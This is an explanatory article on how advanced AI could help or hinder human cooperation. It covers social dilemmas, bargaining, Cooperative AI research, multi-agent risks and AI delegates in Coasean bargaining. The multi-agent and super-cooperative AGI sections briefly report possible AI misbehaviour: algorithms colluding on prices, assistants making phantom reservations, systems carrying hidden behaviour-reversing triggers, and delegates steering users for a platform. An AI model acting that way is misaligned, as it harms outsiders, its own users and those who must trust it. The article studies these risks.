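# Advanced AI and human cooperation problems: how AI could solve them or make them worse

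## What a cooperation problem is, and where AI enters

A cooperation problem arises when several parties could all be better off by acting together but struggle to do so. Climate change, arms races, overfishing and weak preparation for pandemics are all at least partly cooperation problems, because most governments would gain from a joint effort but the joint effort falls short. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove many of the obstacles, for instance by making it easier to negotiate or to check whether others keep their word. The same abilities could also help people make threats, rig markets or race each other towards a result that nobody wants.

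This definition follows *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which describes such problems at every scale, from merging traffic to world peace. One of its examples is pandemic preparedness. Countries would gain from shared disease surveillance and pooled medical supplies. To get them, they would have to divide the burden of a harm that affects some countries more than others, report outbreaks honestly, and keep promises about supplies during a crisis, when the pressure to break them is greatest.

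A problem that one actor could solve alone is not a cooperation problem. A city that has the money to build a bridge over its own river, for example, has an engineering problem. The definition also excludes pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. If two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. This counts possible games rather than actual disputes, and Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is also rare in the real world. They add that a third player almost always gives some pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the third. Cooperation among some parties that harms those left out, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high, is called collusion.

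Game theorists study these situations using small games with explicit payoffs. Researchers also use these games to test AI systems. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), for example, uses them to distinguish free-riding from coordination failures.

### A shared fund

Four players hold 10 each. Each decides how much to put into a common fund, the organiser multiplies the fund by 1.6, and all four receive equal shares whether they gave or not. A unit in the fund therefore returns 0.4 to each player. Someone who gives *g* when the contributions total *G* ends with 10 − *g* + 0.4*G*. If players give either everything or nothing, the payoffs are these:

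| Others who give | You give | You keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

In every row, a player gets 6 more by keeping the money than by giving it. Yet if all four keep it, each ends with 10, and if all four give, each ends with 16. If only one keeps it, that player is a free-rider, someone who enjoys the shared benefit without paying part of the cost. The free-rider ends with 22, and the three givers get 12 each instead of 16. Their loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's action places on people who have no say in it.

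A game of this kind is a social dilemma. Each party gains by not contributing, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off if nobody contributes than if everybody does. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the definition to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who expressed these two conditions as inequalities in 1980. Universal free-riding is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by being the only one to change. A player who gave alone would drop from 10 to 4.

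In experiments, people at first give more than this arithmetic predicts, but most eventually stop contributing. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the game with students in groups of four, with the same return of 0.4 and a stake of 20 per round. They also cite a survey of twelve similar experiments, in which average contributions in the early rounds were between 40% and 60% of the stake, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round.

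Fisheries come close to this game. Each fleet keeps the fish it catches, but every fleet benefits from the fish left to breed. Iceland, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, the United Kingdom and the European Union claim shares of the mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives them scientific advice on how much to catch. ICES (2025) reported that the quotas states set for themselves had led to catches averaging 39% above that advice since 2010, and estimated that the stock was below its safe limit by 2025. The advised catch then fell from 576,958 tonnes for 2025 to 174,357 for 2026, according to World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting*. It has since risen to just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027.

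### A stag hunt

Some cooperation problems involve no temptation to cheat. Two hunters can each go after a hare, which pays 3 whatever the other does, or hunt a stag together, which pays each of them 4. Hunting the stag alone pays 0. These payoffs are from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), which takes the story from Rousseau. The game has two equilibria, because neither hunter wants to switch alone when both hunt stag or when both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the one where they hunt stag.

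Hunting stag is risky because the other hunter may not join. If he joins with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average, which beats 3 only when *p* is above 75%. Someone who thinks the chances are even expects 2 from the stag and sensibly takes the hare. The problem gets much worse as more people are needed. If the hunt needs ten people who decide independently, and the payoffs stay the same, each of the other nine must be about 97% likely to join before stag is the better choice. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

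The stag hunt is a coordination problem, a cooperation problem in which interests largely agree and the difficulty is settling on the same course of action. Talking helps because, as Dafoe and colleagues explain, a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed has every reason to follow through.

Technical standards often work this way. In the 1990s, engineers designed a successor to the internet's original addressing system because the original had too few addresses. Everyone benefits from the larger supply once everyone has moved. But a network that ran only the new system before others moved would have cut itself off from much of the internet, so operators had reason to wait or to pay to run both.

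### Dividing a surplus

Sometimes all parties want a deal but disagree over its terms. Suppose two neighbours can gain a total of 10 from an agreement, and each demands a share. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Five each is an equilibrium, but so is eight and two, since the neighbour who asked for two would get nothing by asking for three. Unlike the hunters, the neighbours disagree about which equilibrium is best, and if both insist on eight, they get nothing.

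A bargainer can get the larger share through a credible commitment or the power to block a deal. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe will be carried out. A neighbour who really cannot accept less than eight will get eight, provided the other neighbour has not made the same commitment. If a road needs ten plots of land, each owner can block it, and the last to sell can ask for most of what the road is worth. A party that withholds its necessary consent to get a larger share is called a holdout, and if all ten owners hold out, the road will not be built.

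A border dispute is a bargain of this sort, where the surplus is what both sides save by ending the quarrel. Canada and Denmark agreed on most of the seabed boundary between Canada and Greenland in 1973, but both kept claiming Hans Island, a bare rock in the middle of the strait. They didn't divide it until 2022, almost fifty years later, even though the stakes were tiny and the two countries were allies.

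Real disputes often contain more than one of these games. The mackerel states have to limit their total catch, which is a social dilemma, and divide it, which is a bargain. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that they have struggled to agree on shares while their combined catch generally stays well above the advised level. Tuna-fishing countries in the Atlantic have a common limit for yellowfin, but *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after twelve years of exceeding the limit, they again failed to agree on how to allocate it. Better science about the stock would not settle how to divide the catch.

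### What people already do about it

People had remedies for these problems long before computers. One of the oldest is to deal with the same partners again. Take a two-person social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner gets 1. Defecting always pays one more. Now let each round carry a 60% chance of another, so that the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Skyrms compares a player who always defects with a "trigger" player, who cooperates until the other defects and never does so again:

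- Two trigger players earn 7.5 each.
- A constant defector who meets a trigger player earns 7, and the trigger player earns 4.
- Two constant defectors earn 5 each.

Cooperating with a trigger player is now better than cheating, but against a constant defector it is better to defect from the start. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating makes sense only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the chance of another round falls below one half, cheating is again the better choice, even against a trigger player.

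Reputation extends this to people who have not met before, since they can choose partners by their record. In a model that Skyrms built with Robin Pemantle, players return more often to partners who have paid off well. The stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the hare hunters gradually copy them, provided that players change partners faster than they change strategies. Countries that share a sea cannot change partners, which may be one reason why decades of repeated dealings have not stopped the overfishing of mackerel. Retaliation is also hard to target, because a state that overfishes in response hurts every other fleet as well as the culprit's.

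Norms and conventions work without any written agreement. Driving on one side of the road is a self-enforcing convention, because nobody gains by breaking it alone. People who break a norm also face disapproval, which can be harsh. Fehr and Gächter recall the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs.

Contracts change the game by making one party's action depend on the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does is enough to remove the temptation to defect. But contracts have transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, negotiating, writing an agreement and enforcing it. They also usually need a court, and sovereign states have no court that can reliably compel them.

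Group members can punish free-riders directly instead of retaliating against the whole group. In half of their rounds, Fehr and Gächter let players see what each member of the group had given and then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone they chose. This raised contributions substantially, although it would have made no difference if players were purely selfish, since none would have paid to punish. In groups that stayed together, the average contribution rose from 7.5 to 17.0 out of 20. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of these players gave everything, whereas 53% of them gave nothing in the last round without it. In groups that were reshuffled every round, the average rose from 3.7 to 11.5, but players did not settle on a common standard. The design made punishment easy because everyone could see exactly who had given what. Higher contributions also did not necessarily leave players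 better off, because each act of punishment took money from both the punisher and the person punished.

Institutions organise all of this at a larger scale, with formal rules and someone to apply them. In their chapter on collective decisions in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) give governments that tax uncooperative behaviour as a standard example. They note that large groups are harder to organise because members are anonymous and enforcement is weak, and that differences in wealth and preferences make it harder still. In a recent attempt to control mackerel fishing, the regional fisheries commission capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members' ships from refuelling or unloading vessels that exceed the cap, as The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*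 (2026) reported when the rules took effect in August. Russia had set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, or 22.5% of the total allowed catch. Those two quota figures imply that the total the commission is policing is about 300,000 tonnes, roughly 70% above what the scientists had advised.

### Where AI comes in

AI can take several places in a cooperation problem, and the distinction matters because each one fails in a different way.

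AI's most modest role is as a tool that translates, forecasts or summarises for people, who still make the decisions. Galaz and colleagues describe language models that condense national climate pledges. For the states that fish for mackerel, a tool might estimate the size of the stock or spot unreported catches.

An AI delegate negotiates or acts for one principal, which may be a person, firm or state. Research on AI alignment usually concerns getting the delegate to do what its principal wants. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem and distinguish it from the "horizontal" problem among several principals. Solving the vertical problem is not enough. In the shared fund example, four perfectly loyal delegates, each told to earn as much as possible in a single round, would all keep their 10.

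An AI mediator proposes terms or statements that the parties may accept. Game theorists use "mediator" for something more powerful. In *CoopEval* (2026), a test of language models in social dilemmas, a mediator makes the move for every player who delegates the choice to it. Suppose it cooperates when both players in a prisoner's dilemma delegate and defects when only one does. Delegating then carries no risk, and if both players delegate, they get the cooperative result. This works only if both trust the mediator to play as announced.

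An AI planner sets rules, allocations or connections for a whole group. Galaz and colleagues cite the AI Economist, in which one learning system sets taxes and subsidies for simulated workers, who keep adjusting their behavior to earn as much as they can. The system's policy outperformed several established policies on total welfare and equality. A planner for the mackerel fishery would set the quotas, but someone would first have to specify whose welfare counts and how much.

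The race between firms and governments to build the most capable AI systems is also a cooperation problem. Everyday use of AI creates smaller ones. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a society in which each person saves effort by passing on AI output unchecked, while everyone depends on somebody having checked it.

Evidence on how AI performs in these places comes from economic and game theory, experiments with people, simulations that contain only AI agents, and markets and public services that already use AI. Theory can isolate a mechanism without showing how often it operates, while field data record what happened, often without establishing the cause. The race to build AI raises most of these questions at once, with the highest stakes.

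## The argument that cooperation is the central problem and that AI cuts both ways

The case for studying AI and cooperation together owes most to Dafoe and colleagues. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Many of the gravest problems people face are cooperation problems.
2. People fail to solve them because they misunderstand one another, cannot communicate reliably, cannot bind themselves to their promises, or lack institutions that make cooperation pay.
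3. AI will change all four of these things.
4. The change can help or harm, depending on which abilities improve and who gets them.

They conclude that researchers should work on cooperation deliberately. Dafoe and five co-authors repeated the call in *Cooperative AI* (*Nature*, 2021), which asks scientists to rethink AI as "deeply social".

Dafoe went further in a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, arguing that global coordination is "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for things to go well. A coordinated world could hold back AI systems it did not trust even if alignment were only partly solved, Dafoe said, whereas great powers with perfectly obedient systems could still fight one another. Dafoe admitted that this was a strong claim, and "sufficient" does seem too strong, because a coordinated world could still misjudge which systems are safe.

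### Is climate change a cooperation problem?

Climate change is a standard example for the first premise. Suppose ten equal countries each choose between a coal plant and a clean one. The clean plant costs 5 more and spares each of the ten countries 1 in damage. A country that built clean alone would pay 5 to gain 1, so each country builds coal. If all ten built clean, each would pay 5 and gain 10. This is the same problem as the shared fund, and the obvious remedy is a treaty.

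Climate treaties have a mixed record. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrialised countries, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it. Meanwhile, the cost of solar power fell by nearly 90% during the 2010s, and countries that had promised little built solar farms because they were cheap.

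In the example, if a clean plant costs only 0.5 more than coal, each country gains by building one whatever the others do, so the dilemma disappears and no treaty is needed. On this view, the world mainly lacked a technology, and an AI system that helped design a better battery might do more for the climate than one that helped draft a better treaty.

One reply is that somebody had to pay for the fall in price. Solar panels became cheap largely because manufacturers learned by making them, and they found early customers because Germany and other governments subsidised solar power when it was still expensive. Those governments were in effect paying for a benefit that the whole world shares, but they acted separately, without a global agreement, and partly to build up their own industries. Competition among Chinese manufacturers drove much of the remaining fall in price. This history suggests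 that clean energy was a cooperation problem, but it doesn't show that better cooperation solved it.

Cheaper technology can also make a treaty easier to reach without removing the need for one. If the clean plant costs 5 more, at least six of the ten countries must build together before each of them comes out ahead, but if it costs only 2 more, three are enough. Some of the problem would remain however cheap solar panels became. A new solar farm does not by itself close a coal plant that its owners have already paid for, and whoever removes carbon dioxide from the air pays for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

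Countries can have opposed interests even when they understand each other well. A state that lives on oil exports, for example, loses if the world stops burning oil. Dafoe and colleagues argue that, in principle, opposed sides can still find a common interest if one can give up something, such as money, to benefit the other. The exception is when one side's gains exactly match the other's losses. If the rest of the world gains more from ending oil use than the exporter loses, some payment to the exporter would leave both better off, and they can bargain over how to divide the surplus. The exporter still loses if nobody makes that payment.

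The objection about unequal power is harder to answer. A low-lying island state emits almost nothing, so it has no cuts to offer in exchange for anyone else's, and people who are not yet born cannot bargain at all. A deal that leaves every party better off than today might have the island pay the polluters to stop. This would count as a success under the definition of a cooperation problem, which measures gains from the parties' starting positions, whether or not those positions are fair.

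The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Many grave problems are partly cooperation problems, but the size of that part varies and can shrink as technology improves. AI could help with either the cooperative or the technical part, but it also uses a great deal of energy. Galaz and colleagues describe its long-run effect on emissions as contested. Some analyses find a possible net benefit, while others expect growing use to outweigh the gains in efficiency. The favourable analyses assume targeted investment and supportive climate policy, so even technical solutions depend partly on governments cooperating well.

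### What cooperation takes and what AI adds

For the second premise, Dafoe and colleagues draw on political science. Some prominent scholars of war and bargaining hold that when rational parties fail to cooperate, either they lack information or they cannot commit themselves. Understanding and communication deal with the lack of information, commitment deals with the rest, and institutions support all three. The authors take two examples through these four capabilities, one from the road and one from pandemic planning:

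| | Self-driving cars | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Judging whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed the car | Knowing enough about each country's risks and means to agree on a fair division of the cost |
| Communication | Warning the cars behind, whatever their make, about debris on the road | Reporting an outbreak, or the poor state of one's hospitals, honestly |
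| Commitment | Making room for a car that promises to keep moving across and not stay in the lane | Promising not to hold back supplies in a crisis, and being believed |
| Institutions | Congestion charges, or an app whose routes leave drivers better off | International bodies that are competent and that governments accept as legitimate |

The four are not interchangeable. Suppose two researchers are choosing a topic. The first is happy with either topic as long as they work together, while the second prefers topic C regardless. Knowing the second researcher's preference is enough for the first to choose C, so both end up on it. Without that knowledge, the first has to guess, and with the authors' payoffs should choose C only if the second is more than about 52% likely to do so. The stag hunters already know the payoffs but need to hear each other's plans. In a prisoner's dilemma played once,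 even players who know everything and can talk as much as they like will each do better by defecting, unless something binds them to cooperate.

AI could help with each of these problems. Machine translation lets people deal with each other without a common language. Faster communication can matter too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a diplomatic message could take more than twelve hours to process, so Washington and Moscow later installed a hotline. New forms of encryption and machine learning allow researchers to analyse many patients' records without seeing them, and a government might use similar methods to share outbreak data that it would otherwise keep secret. Tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors would make it harder to lie about an accident, and software can carry out some contracts automatically. AI can also help design institutions, and researchers have used learning systems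 to design auctions. Dafoe and colleagues see a likely drawback to this, because a voting rule designed by machine might produce better results and still lose public trust if nobody can understand how it works.

More ability does not always lead to more cooperation, even among well-meaning people. If two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, defecting in the tenth is safe because nothing follows it. That makes defecting in the ninth safe as well, and so on back to the first. Players who reason only a few steps ahead can avoid this and keep cooperating. Some evidence suggests a similar effect in people, who may give more to a shared fund when they have to decide quickly. If so, an AI adviser that thinks everything through for its user could reduce contributions.

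### Whether more cooperative ability is good on balance

Dafoe and colleagues themselves list three ways that better cooperation can cause harm. First, people who cooperate better may harm those they exclude. Cryptocurrencies and dark-web reputation systems help criminals trust each other, and a country that grows more united may become more dangerous to its rivals. Second, collusion undermines useful competition, as when students share answers in an exam or sellers fix prices. Pricing algorithms may learn to fix prices without any explicit communication. Third, coercion draws on the same skills as cooperation. Someone who understands what others need also knows where they are vulnerable, and a party that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

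Developing the good uses without the bad would be difficult. Cooperation often needs some coercion. Fehr and Gächter's players, for example, kept contributions up by paying to punish free-riders, and a contract works because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it. *Back-fire Risks*, course material from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which Dafoe helped to found, treats nearly every ability to influence others as useful for both safety and harm. It also concedes that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. Two sellers who fix a price may use the same skills as two states that keep a truce, but the effects on everyone else differ.

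Even so, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative ability tend to improve welfare overall, and they give three reasons.

One argument for helping people cooperate better is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders comes only as a side effect. If many people become better at cooperating, the direct benefits should usually outweigh the harm. But side effects can be larger than the benefits that cause them. Suppose two firms can make a product for 2 per unit, and four buyers each want one unit, which they value at 10, 8, 5 and 4. If competition drives the price down to 2, all four buy and gain 19 between them, while the firms make no profit. If the firms collude, their best price is 8. Only two buyers remain, and they gain 2 between them. The firms gain 12 from colluding, but buyers lose 17, a net loss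 of 5.

The hypothesis concerns "broadly distributed" gains, meaning gains that reach nearly everyone. If the buyers could organise as easily as the firms, they could refuse to pay 8, or offer the firms something in return for a lower price. But two firms can organise much more easily than thousands of customers, and they may also get the best AI tools first. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason for optimism about a period in which only some people have the gains.

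The authors also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out. When two chess players both train, neither gets far ahead of the other, whereas two people who both learn to cooperate both benefit. They think this argument works best for coercion that only redistributes wealth, but they extend it to weapons through deterrence, observing that leaders with nuclear weapons have become far more careful with one another. Chess may be a misleading comparison, because a lost game destroys nothing. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly cannot turn will win, but if neither can turn, they crash. A balance of threats can also be too dangerous even if it holds nearly all the time, and Dafoe later took a darker view of nuclear weapons, telling 80,000 Hours that Cold War brinkmanship had arguably done more expected harm to humanity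 than the world wars because leaders were willing to gamble on a nuclear war.

The last support is historical. Cells joined into larger organisms, and tribes grew into cities, states and a global economy. Dafoe and colleagues take this as a sign that large cooperative structures do better than small parasitic or rival ones. But doing better here means lasting and growing, which doesn't necessarily make members better off. Many states grew by conquest, and many held slaves. Dafoe and colleagues also think competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions, so cooperation grew within groups amid a lot of fighting between them. Humanity as a whole has no rival group to push it to cooperate on the climate or pandemics.

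All this makes the choice of which abilities to develop more important, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring abilities that lend themselves less to coercion. A channel for ordinary talk is fairly safe, since anyone who is worse off for listening can ignore it, and a contract that needs everyone's consent is probably safer than a device that lets one party bind itself alone. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should pursue only skills that robustly raise welfare, and that it first needed a way to measure which ones do. The foundation's research topics still include how far beneficial abilities can be developed ahead of harmful ones.

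### How groups of AI systems can fail

So far the worry has been about what people do with better tools. Another set of problems arises when AI systems deal with each other directly. The fullest catalogue is by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, who sort the failures by what the systems want and what everyone else wants from them:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when systems share a goal but fail to act together on it.
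- **Conflict** occurs when systems with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that another available outcome would have improved on for at least one of them, at no cost to the rest. This includes an overused fishery as well as a war.
- **Collusion** occurs when systems cooperate although people want them to compete.

The authors illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In simulated encounters, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while two copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The failure rate is weak evidence about real roads, because the model is old and the researchers deliberately trained the copies on conflicting conventions. But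 the experiment does show that agents who share a goal can still block an ambulance when they follow different rules, even if each rule is sensible.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which may get worse as systems become more capable, because these problems come from goals rather than a lack of skill. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and cancel all but one at the last minute, and a better assistant would do this faster. They compare AI systems that solve human disputes to adults who stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

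They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Two of them are familiar from Dafoe and colleagues: information that one party has and another lacks, and difficulty in making commitments and building trust. The other five come mostly from connecting many systems together:

- **Network effects:** a small change in the agents or their connections can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
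- **Selection pressures:** training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, can favour badly behaved ones.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** systems that react to each other can form feedback loops, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.
- **Emergent agency:** harmless systems can combine into a group with abilities or goals that none of them has alone.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new openings for attackers.

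These five are a useful addition to the four capabilities, since two parties could understand each other, talk freely and keep their word, and still take part in a crash that neither intended. But the catalogue deliberately leaves out almost all the benefits of AI, including help with cooperation itself, so it is a one-sided guide to whether AI will help or harm overall.

### Whether cooperation comes with capability

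AI systems may become better at cooperating as they become better at everything else. If so, developers can concentrate on making them capable and safe, and leave these cooperation problems for the systems to solve. Dafoe calls the strongest version of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

The *Nature* commentary took the opposite view, that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Dafoe has since softened this, telling 80,000 Hours that almost any AI research will produce some cooperative skill, and that the point of working on it early is to have more of it by the time the systems are powerful. But he also gave reasons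 to doubt the strong version. People can read each other because they share a biology, much of a culture and a fairly narrow range of goals. AI systems might have stranger goals and might accept gambles that almost no person would. They could also contain a hidden trigger that reverses their behaviour, so even a rival who could inspect a system's internal workings might not be able to trust it. The friendliness of today's chatbots doesn't settle the matter either, because each side in a negotiation will want an AI that serves its own interests, not one that is nice to everybody.

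Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) offer a more general reason for doubt in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Developers train most AI systems on a fixed body of text, adjust them against a fixed measure of what people like, and grade them on fixed tests. These stay the same whatever the system does, but people, firms and other AI systems respond to it once it is in use, so it ends up working in different conditions from those it was trained in. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when competing booking systems make phantom reservations for their users and restaurants overbook in response. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables sit empty, even though every system does its job.

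Their formal claim is that optimising against the past can undermine itself. They split the effect of an improvement into two parts:

*change in real performance = direct gain if nobody else reacts + effect of everyone else's reactions*

Suppose an upgrade wins a booking system's users 3 more tables a night in testing. If two rival systems then copy the trick, and each takes 2 tables a night from those users, they end up 1 table worse off than before the upgrade, even though the system scored better in testing. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change that pattern.

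The mathematics is sound, but it assumes, among other things, that other people's reactions hurt the system's user. In a stag hunt their reactions help, because a hunter who becomes more reliable gives the others a reason to join. Trivedi and colleagues therefore show that capable systems can be self-defeating in competitive settings, but not that they usually will be. They also use "cooperation" more broadly than most, to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, so a system could be an excellent negotiator and still not be cooperative in their sense.

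Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a sufficiently intelligent system could simply predict how everyone will react. When a system is new, there are no data on how the world responds to it, and people may change their behaviour if they know someone is forecasting it. Decades of better modelling have not made financial markets predictable over long horizons, partly because traders act on the forecasts. Trivedi and colleagues add that even perfect prediction would not be enough, because people also expect a say in decisions that affect them and may resist even a good plan if it is imposed on them. This second argument seems stronger because it does not depend on any limit to what AI can do. It applies most directly to an AI planner, and much less to a delegate or mediator whose proposals people are free to refuse.

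Competition might also lead to AI systems that cooperate well, if customers abandon those that don't. Trivedi and colleagues reply that competition has this effect only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings, partners who can recognise each other, and a way to punish cheats. Much the same conditions make cooperation work among people, but AI systems often fail to meet them because their owners can retrain them or run them anonymously.

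The three main works, by Dafoe and colleagues, Hammond and colleagues, and Trivedi and colleagues, share authors. Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote all three, and Edward Hughes and Kate Larson co-wrote the first two. Their shared view that cooperation needs special attention is therefore closer to one research community's position than to a finding reached by separate groups. Parts of this view can be tested. Trivedi and colleagues argue that if greater scale were enough to produce cooperation, failures to cooperate should become rarer as models improve, and they want developers to test systems against partners that adapt to them.

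## Theory: what happens when AI makes bargaining cheap

Economics gives a precise reason to hope that AI will help people cooperate. Many worthwhile deals fail only because arranging them costs too much, so people could settle more of their own conflicts if AI made negotiation cheap. The idea goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), an article about businesses whose activities harm their neighbours.

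### Coase's argument in numbers

Suppose a factory has the legal right to emit smoke. Running it is worth 60 to the owner, and the smoke costs each of 100 neighbours 1. The neighbours could pay the owner 80 to close. The owner would gain 20, and each neighbour would pay 0.80 to avoid a loss of 1.

Somebody has to organise the buyout. If finding the neighbours, agreeing on terms and collecting the money costs 0.50 per neighbour, the buyout costs at least 110 in total. Clean air is worth only 100 to the neighbours, so the smoke continues. If AI delegates cut the cost of organising to 0.01 per neighbour, the buyout costs 61 and leaves 39 to share.

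If the neighbours instead have a right to clean air, the owner would need at least 100 to buy their permission to pollute. The owner would pay no more than 60, so the factory closes. If bargaining is free, the smoke stops no matter who holds the right, but the right determines who bears the cost.

Coase made the same point with a cattle-raiser and a crop farmer. A third steer destroys crops worth $3. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means turning that money down. He faces the same cost either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle.

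The economist George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) found dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent, and worked out one that holds. In that version, if people are rational and there are no transaction costs, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the rights. An outcome is efficient if no change could make somebody better off without hurting somebody else. But they will reach the same efficient outcome whoever starts with the rights only if further conditions hold, including that nobody's bid is limited by a lack of money.

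According to Medema, Coase meant the world without transaction costs as a convenient fiction and cared more about the real one. Coase thought that transaction costs could justify direct regulation, for example when smoke affects a vast number of people. If AI greatly reduced those costs, that argument for regulation would be weaker.

### A delegate for everyone

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most detailed picture of what might follow. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI delegate that learns its owner's preferences and bargains with millions of other delegates. AI delegates have already traded on people's behalf in an experiment called Project Deal, but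 no system exists on the scale he imagines.

In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck wants to use a residential street. A delegate whose owner has a child with asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks. If the residents together ask for 6 and a detour would cost the truck's operator 4, the truck takes the detour. If the detour would cost 10, the operator pays the residents and the truck uses the street. When a neighbour in labour has to reach hospital, everyone's delegate drops the price to zero. Krier contrasts this with a London neighbourhood where he once lived, which closed its roads to cars at certain times and annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. With delegates, a taxi driver could pay to drive through.

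Another example is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. The developer's delegate looks for a price at which every homeowner will agree. If the residents value their view more than the developer values the site, the building doesn't go up; otherwise, it does, and they are better off for it. Krier expects some residents to demand absurd sums, so he adds three safeguards:

- Homeowners can form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.
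- People who repeatedly name extreme prices lose voting weight or pay a regular charge based on the price they claim. Economists call such a charge a Harberger tax.
- A group that blocks a project must compensate everyone who would have gained from it, such as people who would have paid lower rents.

Easier bargaining could also help people who are hard to organise. Krier suggests that the AI delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. This partly answers the worry that two firms can collude far more easily than thousands of customers can resist them.

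Some deals would still fail for trivial reasons. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's software that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's software that ends the negotiation after two. It also describes a dozen delegates requesting the same licence at once, which leads the owner's delegate to raise its price until they all refuse. More flexible AI systems should avoid the first mistake. The second is harder to avoid because a sudden rush of requests may reflect real demand.

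### Delegates in ordinary markets

Markets are a more modest test of the idea, since people there already bargain and pay. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that transaction costs come from the kind of work AI could do cheaply. An AI delegate doesn't get tired or impatient. It could start negotiating for a holiday rental eighteen months ahead and talk to many landlords at once.

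They are most hopeful about market designs that work well on paper but take people too much effort. One of these is deferred acceptance, in which each job seeker applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the applicants they like best and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. But people have to rank all their options, and nobody wants to rank thousands of jobs. An AI delegate could rank them from a description of what its owner wants.

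A delegate could also ask questions that a person would find awkward. A job seeker may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question suggests they may be planning to have a child. If every applicant's delegate has to ask all legally permitted questions and pass on only the relevant answers, the questions reveal nothing to the employer about any particular applicant.

Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open. When the internet made it easy to compare prices, many economists expected different sellers' prices for the same product to converge, but they largely didn't. Firms may respond to AI delegates by making their prices harder to compare. They may also use what delegates reveal about their users to charge each customer more. A delegate may also not act solely in its user's interest. Shahidi and colleagues compare a delegate provided by a shopping site to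 the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Such a delegate is convenient, but it may steer people towards whatever suits the site.

### Free-riders and holdouts

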